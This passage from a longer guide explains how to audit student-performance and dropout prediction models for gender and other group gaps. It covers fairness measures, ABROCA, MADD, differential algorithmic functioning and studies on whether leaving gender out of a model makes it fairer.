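| Gender's rank depends on the explanation method | Switch the recorded gender, and separately retrain without it, to measure the effects directly |
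| Gender has low importance but affects many flags | Count the flags that change at the threshold the school actually uses |
| Artificial training data distorts the importances | Retrain without the artificial students and compare the rankings |
| The model's owner supplies a misleading explanation | Let an independent auditor run the model and compare its predictions |

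## How is a student model audited for differences between groups?

An audit compares a model's predictions for each group with the students' actual results. The auditor needs the predicted risks, the threshold, the students' results and their gender, even if gender isn't an input to the model. The auditor doesn't have to see inside the model.

Computer scientists have introduced more than 20 measures of fairness, as Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*. Most audits of student models use a few of these, which compare how often the model flags students in each group or how often it is wrong about them.

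### Five conditions

In these formulas, P means probability and the vertical bar means "among".

- *Demographic parity*: P(flagged | girls) = P(flagged | boys)
- *Equal opportunity*: P(flagged | girls who fail) = P(flagged | boys who fail)
- *Equalized odds*: equal opportunity, and also P(flagged | girls who pass) = P(flagged | boys who pass)
- *Predictive parity*: P(fail | flagged girls) = P(fail | flagged boys)
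- *Calibration*: P(fail | girls with risk r) = P(fail | boys with risk r) = r, for every r

Suppose the school with the year group of 100 pupils flags every pupil who has failed before. It flags 10 girls, of whom 5 go on to fail, and 20 boys, of whom 14 go on to fail.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 5/9 = 0.56 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 5/41 = 0.12 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
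| Precision (share of flagged pupils who fail) | 5/10 = 0.50 | 14/20 = 0.70 |

These flags violate the first four conditions. Calibration depends on the predicted risks that the flags are based on. The model with gender is calibrated for both girls and boys, because its predicted risks match their actual failure rates. The model without gender is calibrated for the year group as a whole but not for either gender, since it overestimates the girls' risk and underestimates the boys'.

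Some fairness measures compare different rates depending on whether a paper codes "pass" or "at risk" as the positive class. In a worked example by Le Quy and colleagues, where a pass is positive, the model wrongly predicts that 4 of 10 failing women and 5 of 10 failing men will pass. They call this a gap of 0.10 in "predictive equality". If "at risk" is positive, the same gap is in true positive rates (0.60 for women and 0.50 for men), so it violates equal opportunity. Their "equal opportunity" gap of 0.025 becomes a gap in false positive rates. Equalized odds is the same condition under both codings. Their demographic parity gap of 0.032 is mistaken because it compares the shares of men and women who actually passed. The gap in predicted passes is 0.014.

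### Who is harmed

A prediction that a student will drop out is neither good nor bad in itself, as Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) argue in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*. The table shows who loses in the year group of 100 if being flagged brings extra teaching, and who loses if it brings stigma, such as lower expectations from teachers.

| Measure | If a flag brings help | If a flag brings stigma |
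|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Girls get help half as often | Boys carry the label twice as often |
| True positive rate | Girls who are going to fail miss out more often | Boys who are going to fail carry the label more often |
| False positive rate | Little harm: more boys get help they didn't need | Boys who are going to pass get a wrong label more often |
| Precision | More of the help for girls goes to pupils who would have passed | A flagged girl is more likely to have a wrong label |

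If flags bring stigma, the choice between the last two measures matters a lot. Boys who pass are more likely than girls who pass to be flagged, but half of the flagged girls pass, compared with 30 percent of the flagged boys.

The choice also depends on whether the school trusts its recorded outcomes. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric*, Verger and colleagues, who developed one of the education measures described below, recommend equalized odds when the outcomes are trustworthy, and demographic parity when past bias may have distorted them in ways nobody can fully trace. Predictive parity and calibration suit the staff, who have to decide how seriously to take the prediction.

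Gardner and colleagues reject demographic parity for student models. Women drop out of online data science courses more often than men, and a model that has to flag both equally often can't direct more help to women. Among the 100 pupils, a perfect model would violate demographic parity by flagging 18 percent of the girls and 40 percent of the boys. But part of that difference may be label bias, which the model would reproduce.

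A useless model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Le Quy and colleagues tested a model with a built-in fairness correction on the records of 20,798 American law students. The model had no gap between white and other students in predicted pass rate or in either error rate, apparently because it predicted that everyone would pass the bar exam.

### The threshold

The rates in an audit belong to one threshold. For the model with gender, the results for girls and boys are:

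| Threshold | Flag rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 and 1.00 | 0.56 and 1.00 | 0.12 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.56 and 0.70 | 0.12 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0 and 0.40 | 0 and 0.70 | 0 and 0.20 | No flagged girls, and 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both models flag the same 30 pupils, so an audit of the flags can't distinguish the model with gender from the one without. At 0.55, the model with gender flags 20 boys and no girls, while the other still flags all 30 pupils. The change is sudden because the model with gender gives every girl with an earlier failure a risk of exactly 0.50. A model with more inputs would spread the risks out, and the flag rates would change more gradually.

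The grade that counts as failing is a second threshold, and Le Quy and colleagues found that this choice also affects the measured gaps.

A college with a fixed number of advisers may flag the students with the highest predicted risks. This can disadvantage a group for which the model has little data, because, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out, groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme risks. Suppose 30 percent of full-time students and 30 percent of part-time students fail, but the college has hardly any data on the part-time students. The model gives every part-time student a risk of 0.30, while it gives a third of the full-time students 0.70 and the rest 0.10. These risks can be perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet a threshold of 0.50 flags no part-time students.

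### Why a model can't meet every condition

The best-known dispute about these measures concerned COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than it did white defendants. Others replied that its risk estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score generally can't be fair in both ways.

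An audit can check three conditions: the model is calibrated in each group, students who have the outcome get the same average predicted risk in both groups, and so do students who don't have it. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the outcome is equally common in both groups.

The year group of 100 shows why. If a model is calibrated, the girls' average risk must equal their failure rate of 0.18, and the boys' must equal 0.40. Let a be the average risk of pupils who fail and b the average risk of pupils who pass, and suppose both are the same for girls and boys. Then:

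0.18a + 0.82b = 0.18

0.40a + 0.60b = 0.40

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. The actual model with gender is calibrated but imperfect, so its averages have to differ between girls and boys. Among pupils who fail, the average predicted risk is 0.32 for girls and 0.55 for boys. Among pupils who pass, it is 0.15 for girls and 0.30 for boys.

A similar result holds for yes-or-no flags, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed. It follows from how the rates are defined:

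false positive rate = true positive rate × failure rate / (1 − failure rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

If girls and boys had the same true positive rate and the same precision, the first and last factors would be equal for both. The middle factor is 0.22 for girls and 0.67 for boys, so the boys' false positive rate would be about three times the girls', unless every flag was correct. With failure rates of 20 percent for girls and 22 percent for boys, the boys' rate would be only 13 percent higher. The conflict is therefore serious only in a school where one group fails much more often than the other.

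Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. The proof applies to any method of estimating the risks, so a teacher who estimates them by hand faces the same limits.

### ABROCA

Three measures for auditing student models come from education research or from the study of educational tests. The most common is ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, which Gardner and colleagues introduced. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and AUC is the area under it. ABROCA is the area between the curves of two groups:

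ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_girls(t) − ROC_boys(t)| dt

Here t is the false positive rate. ABROCA is 0 if the curves coincide and can't exceed 0.5 unless the model does worse than guessing for one of the groups.

Among the 100 pupils, the AUC is 0.72 for girls and 0.75 for boys, a difference of 0.03. The girls' ROC curve is higher at false positive rates below 0.16, and the boys' is higher above that. Subtracting one AUC from the other partly cancels these differences, while ABROCA adds the gaps in both directions, for a total of 0.05. Gardner and colleagues consider this important because a school may use the same predictions for several purposes, each with its own threshold.

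However, ABROCA can miss differences between groups at a single threshold, because it compares girls and boys at the same false positive rate, which they may reach at different thresholds. The models with and without gender rank the girls in the same order, and the boys too, so both have an ABROCA of 0.05. But at a threshold of 0.55, one model flags ten girls and the other flags none. Le Quy and colleagues tested six models on the law school data. The one with the lowest ABROCA, 0.03, predicted a pass more often for white students than for others, by 52 percentage points.

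Chance also inflates ABROCA. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), Borchers and Baker simulated models that worked equally well for two groups, with an AUC of 0.8 in both. The true ABROCA was therefore 0. They drew 1,000 samples of each size:

| Students in the test set | Median ABROCA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Random variation in the curves always adds to the area between them. With 100 test students, the range containing 95 percent of the results started at 0.03, so a researcher could easily report a bias that didn't exist. The problem was worse when one group or one outcome was rare, as is usual in dropout prediction.

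These results suggest that small reported values may be due to chance. Gardner and colleagues found average ABROCAs for gender of 0.018 to 0.035, depending on the model, in 44 online courses. Chance alone would produce values of that size in a test set of 1,000 students. Their courses had about 25,000 test students on average, so chance should explain much less of their result, but few schools or universities have so much data.

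Borchers (2025) proposes a remedy in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. The auditor randomly reassigns the group labels among the students many times and recalculates ABROCA each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the values from the shuffled labels exceed the real one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This test avoids false alarms but often misses real differences. With 500 students in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 test students. If 90 percent of the students belonged to one group, even 2,000 weren't enough to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. Borchers notes that test sets in higher education rarely exceed 2,000 students, so many findings of "no bias" may only mean that the studies were too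 small.

### MADD

Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model "MADD"?*, object that measures like ABROCA only compare how accurate a model is for each group. Their model absolute density distance, or MADD, ignores the outcomes and compares the predictions themselves. The auditor divides the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bins, finds the share of each group's predictions in each bin, and adds up the differences:

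MADD = Σ |share of girls in bin k − share of boys in bin k|

MADD is 0 if the two groups' predictions have the same distribution and 2 if the distributions don't overlap. Half the MADD is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change for its distribution to match the other group's.

For the 100 pupils, the model without gender assigns a risk of 0.143 to 80 percent of girls and 60 percent of boys, and 0.633 to the rest. Its MADD is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The model with gender never gives a girl and a boy the same risk, so its MADD is 2, the maximum. ABROCA did not detect this difference at all.

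But a MADD of 2 can come from predictions that are close together. With bins 0.01 wide, it would be 2 if every girl had a risk of 0.30 and every boy 0.32. The MADD can also depend heavily on the bin width. With bins 0.25 wide, the MADD of the model with gender falls from 2 to 0.4, because 0.10 and 0.20 now share a bin, as do 0.50 and 0.70.

The follow-up article on MADD therefore derives the best bin width. For groups of n₀ and n₁ students, it is on the order of ((√n₀ + √n₁) / √(n₀n₁))^(2/3), and probably somewhat less. With 1,000 students in each group, this is about 0.16, compared with 0.01 in the original study. The team's software searches for a range of widths over which MADD stays stable.

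On one Open University course, Verger and colleagues compared students from richer and poorer neighbourhoods. A logistic regression and a decision tree both had an ABROCA of 0.03, but the regression's MADD was 1.85 and the tree's was 0.85. The narrow bins make the exact figures hard to interpret. The researchers also recommend plotting the two distributions. Unlike MADD, the plot shows which group has the higher predictions and whether the model gives many members of a group the same prediction.

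### Comparing students with the same record

Test developers have long checked whether a question is harder for women than for men of equal ability. According to *FairTree* (2026), ignoring such differences biases test results. Suk and Han (2023) adapted the idea to algorithms in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, calling it differential algorithmic functioning (DAF).

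The school first chooses a "fair attribute" W, meaning something it considers a legitimate reason for a flag. A model is free of DAF if, for every value of W:

P(flagged | girls with W) = P(flagged | boys with W)

If W is earlier failure, the model with gender has no DAF at a threshold of 0.50, because it flags every student with an earlier failure and nobody else. At 0.55 it has DAF, because it flags only the boys with an earlier failure. Demographic parity fails at both thresholds.

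DAF is *uniform* if the odds of a flag differ between the groups by the same factor at every level of W, and *nonuniform* otherwise. One way to test for it is to fit a logistic regression to the flags:

log-odds of a flag = α₀ + α₁W + α₂G + α₃WG

G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The DAF is uniform if α₃ is zero but α₂ isn't, and nonuniform if α₃ isn't zero, for example because the model flags boys more readily among weak pupils and girls more readily among strong ones. The older Mantel-Haenszel test sorts pupils into bands by W and adds up the differences across bands, so it can miss opposite differences that cancel out. A third test uses machine learning to predict the flags from W and compares the errors for the two groups, so it doesn't assume that the logistic formula is right.

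Suk and Han tried this on a model that predicted which of 11,532 American children would repeat kindergarten. W combined six test scores. Demographic parity failed for gender at every threshold from 0.25 to 0.50. They found nonuniform DAF for gender at thresholds up to 0.40 but not above, and concluded that a higher threshold can make the model free of DAF. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because few children repeat kindergarten and a higher threshold flags even fewer, which makes any difference harder to detect.

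Pan and Zhang applied the method to predictions of which American high school students would drop out in *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*. Their neural network showed no DAF for gender at any threshold from 0.25 to 0.90, but it treated Black and white students differently at thresholds below about 0.51. They advise developers to publish the range of thresholds in which an audit finds no bias.

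The weak point of differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) is the choice of W, the fair attribute that the audit holds constant. Pan and Zhang included family income and status in W, while Suk and Han treated poverty as a protected attribute. An audit that holds income constant can't detect a disadvantage that works through income. Suk and Han say that DAF shows only potential unfairness, which people then have to investigate.

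### Small groups and intersecting groups

A gap of 0.14 in true positive rates, as among the 100 pupils, sounds large. But it rests on 9 girls and 20 boys who failed. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for a gap between two rates a and b is:

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n_a + b(1 − b)/n_b)

Here the gap in error rates is 0.14 ± 0.38, so the data are compatible with an error rate 53 percentage points higher for boys or 24 points higher for girls. With ten times as many pupils and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.27. The estimated gap in flag rates, 0.20, is more precise, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.38, because it uses all 100 pupils. A school can therefore often measure a gap in flag rates with much less data than it needs to measure a gap in error rates.

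The formula is unreliable with as few as nine students. A common alternative is the bootstrap. The auditor draws many new samples from the students at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap in each. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If some students appear twice in the data, as in the Portuguese files, the auditor should draw students rather than records, or the interval will be too narrow.

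Separate checks of gender and income can also miss a problem that affects only one combination of the two. Suppose the true positive rates are:

| | Poorer pupils | Richer pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Boys | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If each group has equally many failing pupils, the rate is 0.65 for girls, boys, poorer pupils and richer pupils. Comparing girls with boys, and poorer pupils with richer ones, would therefore not reveal that the model misses half of the poorer girls who fail.

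Checking every combination runs into the sample-size problem. Two genders, five ethnic groups and two income levels make 20 groups, and the 29 failing pupils in the year group of 100 would average fewer than two per group. Borchers and Baker note that even in research datasets, such subgroups usually have hundreds of students rather than thousands. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Suk and Han, 2024) extends DAF to intersecting groups. *FairTree* describes another approach from test research, in which software searches for the combinations of characteristics that make a difference and presents them as a decision tree. An auditor using this approach should confirm the result on new students, because a search through many groups will nearly always find a gap by chance.

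### The four-fifths rule

Some auditors report whether one group's rate is at least 80 percent of another's. This threshold comes from hiring guidelines that American federal agencies issued in 1978. Under those guidelines, a selection rate for one sex or ethnic group generally counted as evidence of adverse impact if it was below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

The four-fifths rule is a weak test for an early warning system. In hiring, being selected is clearly the good result, but a flag may be good or bad. Suppose a model flags 5 percent of girls and 10 percent of boys. If being flagged counts as the good result, the ratio of the two rates is 0.50, which fails the rule's 0.80 threshold. If not being flagged counts as the good result, the ratio is 90/95, or 0.95, which passes.

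The rule also does not account for which students actually fail. For the year group of 100, a perfect model would have a ratio of flag rates of 0.18/0.40, or 0.45, which is worse than the imperfect model's 0.50. Flags assigned at random would pass in a large school. In a small school, a ratio can fall below 0.80 by chance.

### Dividing a gap among the inputs

Once an auditor has found a gap, Shapley values can show which inputs contribute to it. The method is the same as for a single prediction, except that v(S) is the gap when the model has only the inputs in S.

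At a threshold of 0.55, the model with gender has a gap in flag rates of 0.40. If the model uses neither gender nor earlier failure, every pupil has a risk of 0.29 and nobody is flagged. If it uses only gender, the risks are 0.35 for boys and 0.22 for girls, so again nobody is flagged. If it uses only earlier failure, pupils with an earlier failure have a risk of 0.60 and are flagged, and the gap is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

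| Order | Added by gender | Added by earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gender first | 0 | 0.40 |
| Earlier failure first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Gender accounts for a quarter of the gap and earlier failure for the rest. At a threshold of 0.50, gender would account for none of it. The same calculation divides the gap in true positive rates, which is 0.70 at a threshold of 0.55, into 0.28 due to gender and 0.42 due to earlier failure.

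These shares don't predict what would happen if the school removed an input. Retraining without gender would reduce the flag-rate gap at 0.55 from 0.40 to 0.20, twice as much as gender's share suggests. The shares also don't show whether an input is legitimate.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) calculates each input's contribution separately for each group, then compares the results. The separate figures can affect what a school should do. Suppose flagged students get help, and homework data raise the flag rate by 10 points for boys and 4 points for girls. Removing the data would narrow the gap by 6 points, but both groups would get less help. If the data instead raise the boys' rate by 3 points and lower the girls' by 3, removing them narrows the gap by the same amount and gives girls more help. The paper also derives a test of whether an input's contribution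 differs significantly between groups. On American census data, the test gave results consistent with the bootstrap and took less computing time.

### The steps of an audit

1. Write down what staff will do with a flag, and who could be harmed by getting one or by missing one.
2. Decide whether the recorded outcome is trustworthy. Then choose the measures, and the size of gap that would matter, before looking at any results.
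3. List the groups, including important combinations, and count how many students in each failed and passed. If a group has only nine failing students, plan to combine several years or several schools.
4. Collect predictions for real students whom the developers did not use in training. If flagged students have already received help, some will have passed because of it and will look like false positives, so use results from before the system started if possible.
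5. Fill in the table of true and false positives and negatives for each group at the threshold the school really uses. Check which outcome the software codes as positive.
6. Calculate the gaps with their confidence intervals, and check calibration in each group.
7. Repeat the calculation at other thresholds the school might adopt.
8. Compare students with the same record, and state which attributes the comparison treats as fair.
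9. Divide any substantial gap among the inputs and look for its cause, such as a biased mark or missing data on one group.
10. Publish the group sizes, the inconclusive results and the choices made in building the model, which *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) also asks developers to report. Repeat the audit when the school changes the model, the threshold or the help it offers.

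## Does leaving gender out make the model fairer?

Fairness through unawareness means leaving a protected attribute out of a model's inputs. If two students differ only in gender, a model without gender gives them the same prediction. Girls and boys can still get different predictions on average, because their other inputs differ. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness research, gives this as the reason unawareness is generally insufficient.

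Whether removing gender helps also depends on the measure. In the year group of 100 pupils, with a threshold of 0.60, the results are:

| Girls and boys | Model with gender | Model without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0 and 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0 and 0.70 | 0.56 and 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0 and 0.20 | 0.12 and 0.20 |
| Average predicted risk (actual failure rates: 0.18 and 0.40) | 0.18 and 0.40 | 0.24 and 0.34 |

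The first three gaps shrink because the model now also flags ten girls with an earlier failure. But it is no longer calibrated for either gender. In the music course, removing gender created a gap. Invented examples can't show which case is more common in real schools, so several teams have compared models trained with and without protected attributes.

### Four public datasets

The widest comparison, by Cohausz and colleagues, covers four datasets: OULAD, xAPI-Edu, the Portuguese data, and the test scores of 12,411 engineering students in Colombia. They published the accuracy results in 2023 and the fairness results in 2024. On each dataset, they trained linear models and boosted trees with different sets of inputs and tested them on each fifth of the data in turn. They removed all the demographic features together, between 4 and 25 per dataset, so the results don't isolate the effect of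 removing gender.

The table shows results for boosted trees. For the first two datasets, it gives the typical error in predicting a score, so lower is better. For the other two, it gives the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Guessing | Demographic features only | Study-related features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian engineering students (error) | 23.1 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
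| Portuguese data (error) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| xAPI-Edu (F1) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OULAD (F1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Once the models had study-related features, demographic features made almost no difference to accuracy, and this was also true of the linear models. Without study-related features, demographic features clearly improved accuracy in the Colombian and xAPI-Edu data. A college that makes predictions before it has any student results may therefore lose some accuracy by leaving demographic features out.

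Demographic features alone seem worthless in OULAD partly because of the measure used. Predicting a pass for everyone scores 0.81 only if a pass counts as the positive class, and would score 0 if "at risk" were the positive class. About a third of these students failed, and demographic features may rarely push a student's estimated risk above one half, so a model could contain useful information and still predict a pass for nearly everyone. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* reports AUCs of 0.65 to 0.72 on one OULAD course from almost entirely demographic inputs, so background does help to rank those students by risk.

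The models also used unnecessary demographic features. When study-related features were the only other inputs, demographic features accounted for 8 to 32 percent of the total importance, depending on the dataset and the type of model. In the boosted trees for the Portuguese data, they accounted for 26 percent, although including them made the error slightly larger.

Cohausz and colleagues deleted the demographic coefficients from the trained linear models and recalculated the predictions. The predicted class changed for 33 percent of the OULAD students and 11 percent of the xAPI-Edu students. Predicted grades in the Portuguese data changed by an average of 0.28 points on a scale of 0 to 20.

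These figures measure how much the models used the features, because the researchers deleted the features without retraining the models. Retraining can give a very different result. In the hypothetical school that predicts maths scores from reading scores and gender, the formula adds 10.6 points for a boy, and the model flags 12 percent of boys. If the school deletes the 10.6 points without retraining, every boy's predicted score falls by that amount and the model flags 42 percent of boys. If the school retrains the model without gender, the rest of the formula adjusts and the model flags 21 percent. A school could make the same mistake by blanking the gender column in a working system without retraining it.

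### Did the gaps shrink?

To measure fairness, Cohausz and colleagues divided the lowest group's rate of favorable predictions by the highest group's, so that 1 means demographic parity. They averaged this ratio over all the demographic features. With boosted trees, removing those features left the average at 0.90 in the Colombian data and 0.87 in the Portuguese data, and raised it from 0.79 to 0.82 in OULAD. The average changed much only in xAPI-Edu, where it rose from 0.42 to 0.59. The ratio that changed most there was the one for which parent was responsible for the student, not the one for the student's gender.

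Gender was the least unequal demographic feature in three of the four datasets. After the removal, its ratio was 0.99 in the Colombian data and 0.97 in OULAD. In xAPI-Edu, it was 0.85 with boosted trees and 0.71 with the linear model. The linear model's ratio is below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold, even though every other demographic feature was more unequal.

The ratio of 0.99 does not rule out a large gap in flag rates, because the researchers compared average predicted scores for the two datasets with numerical outcomes. In the hypothetical school, the model without gender predicts an average maths score of 68 for girls and 63 for boys, a ratio of 0.93, but it flags 10 percent of girls and 21 percent of boys, a ratio of less than one half.

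One result from the real data suggests that removing demographic features can widen a gap. When Cohausz and colleagues removed them from the boosted-tree model of the Portuguese data, the ratio for travel time to school fell from 0.87 to 0.80. They suggest that travel time had been correcting for its own influence on other inputs, as gender did in the music course. But only about 2 percent of the records, or roughly 20, belong to students with the longest journeys. Each test set would contain about four of them, so the change could easily be due to chance.

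### Dropout at two universities

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used the records of 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 on fully online degrees at one of the largest public universities in the United States. Their models used background data and first-term results to predict who would not return the following autumn. One version used all 58 inputs, while the other left out gender, membership of an underrepresented ethnic minority, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need.

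They trained the models on earlier intakes and tested them on the students who entered in 2018, as a university would have to do in practice. The results for boosted trees were:

| | Online: with and without | On campus: with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% and 75.6% | 83.9% and 83.9% |
| True positive rate | 67.3% and 67.1% | 54.1% and 54.1% |
| False positive rate | 17.6% and 17.7% | 10.9% and 10.9% |

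None of the differences was statistically significant, and the gaps between groups hardly changed. With or without the protected attributes, the models worked unequally well on campus for all four pairs of groups, especially in the share of dropouts they found.

Yu and colleagues tested two explanations. The first, that the four attributes barely predict who drops out, was well supported. A model with only these attributes and their combinations explained almost nothing (0.006 on a scale where 0 means no improvement on guessing from the overall rate). Among on-campus students in the test data, 15.6 percent of men and 14.0 percent of women dropped out, so there was little gender difference to learn. The second explanation, that the other inputs already reveal the attributes, was plausible only for gender, which those inputs predicted moderately well.

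The researchers did find an effect when they ranked students by predicted risk. Among online students, adding the attributes moved women up by 50 places on average and men down by 88, although men dropped out more often (49.5 percent versus 40.7 percent). Students with high financial need also moved down, and they too dropped out more often than other students. The shifts are small, since the gap of 139 places between women and men is about 2 percent of the list of 6,939 students.

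Yu and colleagues consider this fairer because the groups with more dropouts ended up with relatively lower risk rankings. That makes sense if a high ranking stigmatizes students. But if advisers use the rankings to decide whom to call and help, adding the attributes moved help slightly away from men and poorer students, who were dropping out more.

Adding gender lowered the ranking of men, even though they drop out more. This may be because men had weaker records on the other inputs, so the model without gender overestimated their risk. Reading scores had a similar effect on the predicted maths scores in the hypothetical school. If that is the reason, adding gender would make the predicted risks more accurate for both groups. The three measures in the table can't confirm this, but checking calibration for men and women would show whether it is true.

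Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison in *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, using three years of dropout data from one programme at a large Australian university. Including the protected attributes again had only a marginal effect on accuracy and fairness. They conclude that including an attribute matters if it correlates with the outcome and is also an important input to the model.

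This rule of thumb is useful because a school can check both conditions before it decides. Checking only the first isn't enough, because in the music course gender has no correlation with the outcome, yet removing it creates a gap.

### American high schools

Pan and Zhang got less uniform results. They used a national survey of 17,332 American students, of whom 2,714 had dropped out of high school at some point, and made predictions from data collected in the first term of ninth grade. They trained five types of model with and without gender and ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.50, the true positive rates were:

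| Type of model | With gender and ethnicity | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.604 |
| Random forest | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| Boosted trees | 0.486 | 0.479 |
| Support vector machine | 0.711 | 0.716 |
| Neural network | 0.724 | 0.737 |

Only logistic regression changed much when gender was left out, and it improved. In a test set of about 3,470 students, it would have identified about 62 more of the 543 dropouts, with about 82 more false alarms. Its AUC also rose from 0.713 to 0.744, so the improvement did not come only from flagging more students.

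Two extra inputs shouldn't do so much damage to a simple model trained on nearly 14,000 students. The cause may be the artificial dropouts, blended from real ones, that Pan and Zhang added to the training data for three of the five models, including this one. They may have distorted the weight of gender or ethnicity, as with immigration status in the PISA 2022 model. This explanation is only a guess, because the random forest and the boosted trees were also trained on artificial dropouts and hardly changed.

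Leaving out gender and ethnicity made Pan and Zhang's neural network fairer between ethnic groups but less fair between girls and boys. They compared students with similar maths results, school engagement and family status. With gender and ethnicity as inputs, the network treated girls and boys alike, but not all ethnic groups. For example, it treated Asian and white students differently at thresholds from 0.35 to 0.80. Without these inputs, the ethnic differences almost disappeared, but a difference between girls and boys appeared at thresholds from about 0.48 to 0.63. That range includes 0.50, the threshold a school would probably try first.

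Logistic regression behaved differently. It was biased at every threshold when it used the protected attributes, but without them the ethnic differences nearly vanished and the gender difference shrank.

Pan and Zhang suggest that a school concerned about gender could keep both gender and ethnicity in the neural network, while one concerned about ethnicity could leave both out. Their experiment doesn't quite support this choice, because they removed the two attributes together. It doesn't show what would happen if a school removed only ethnicity, which might be the best option. The tests also show only whether a difference was statistically significant, and a small change in the predictions can alter that result.

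### Removing everything that gender influences

A stricter policy removes gender and also every input that gender influences. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation* tried this on the Portuguese data, after using software to draw a causal diagram. The researchers measured how far apart the predicted grades of girls and boys were, roughly in grade points on the scale of 0 to 20:

| | All inputs | Without gender | Without gender and everything it influences |
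|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in mathematics | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Gap in Portuguese | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Typical error in mathematics | 2.03 | 2.01 | 4.17 |
| Typical error in Portuguese | 1.20 | 1.19 | 2.82 |

The errors are from a linear model. Removing only gender did not change the gap in mathematics and narrowed the gap in Portuguese by about a sixth, with no loss of accuracy. The stricter policy closed most of both gaps but more than doubled the errors.

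The researchers interpret the loss of accuracy as a sign that the predictions depended heavily on gender. A simpler explanation is that they had also removed the two earlier period grades, along with absences and study time, because the diagram showed gender influencing them. Those two grades are by far the best predictors in this dataset, for girls and boys alike, so the result mainly shows how useful earlier grades are and provides very little evidence about the value of gender.

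It also shows why a school can't solve the problem by removing more inputs. Almost any useful information about a student's progress may differ a little between girls and boys.

### The case for keeping gender as an input

Accuracy is usually about the same with or without protected attributes, so the dispute is mostly about other things. Yu and colleagues favour including the attributes. They argue that a model should reflect inequalities in society, and that deliberately leaving the attributes out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology, which critics regard as a racist way of defending existing conditions.

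Baker and colleagues accept part of this argument. Suppose a school suspends Black pupils for behaviour that earns white pupils a milder punishment. A model that leaves out ethnicity will only show that suspended pupils tend to drop out, and staff may blame the pupils' behaviour and overlook how the school punishes them. But Baker and colleagues doubt that adding ethnicity would solve the problem. Staff who see it listed as a reason for a pupil's high risk may decide that the cause lies in the pupil's culture, or that the school can't do anything about it.

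An explanation that lists "male" as a risk factor doesn't show whether boys get harsher marks or do less homework. A school can see the inequality far more easily by comparing failure rates and grades by gender, which it can do whether or not gender is an input. The argument that leaving gender out ignores inequality is therefore a strong reason to keep the data, but it gives little support for putting gender into the model.

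Accuracy is a better argument where it applies. Baker and colleagues cite work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which taking ethnicity into account substantially improved predictions of college grades. They also cite earlier work by Yu's team in which adding demographic information made predictions of course grades substantially worse. Baker's team suggests the results may differ partly because Yu's team had many more other inputs. This fits the results from the four public datasets, where demographic features were useful only when little other data was available.

 

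A distorted input, like the first test in the music course, is another good reason to keep gender in the model, but the experiments above include no clear example involving gender.

### The case for leaving gender out

Baker and colleagues make three main arguments for leaving demographic features out of the inputs. The first is about what staff can do with a prediction. A school can act on absences, but it can't change a pupil's gender or easily find a homeless pupil somewhere to live. If homelessness leads to absences and also causes dropout in other ways, a model that includes both may give less weight to absences, which the school could act on.

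Removing the demographic feature gives the other input more weight but also makes it a partial proxy for the removed feature, as happened with earlier failure among the 100 pupils. Staff who assume the weight reflects only the input's own effect will overestimate how much that input matters.

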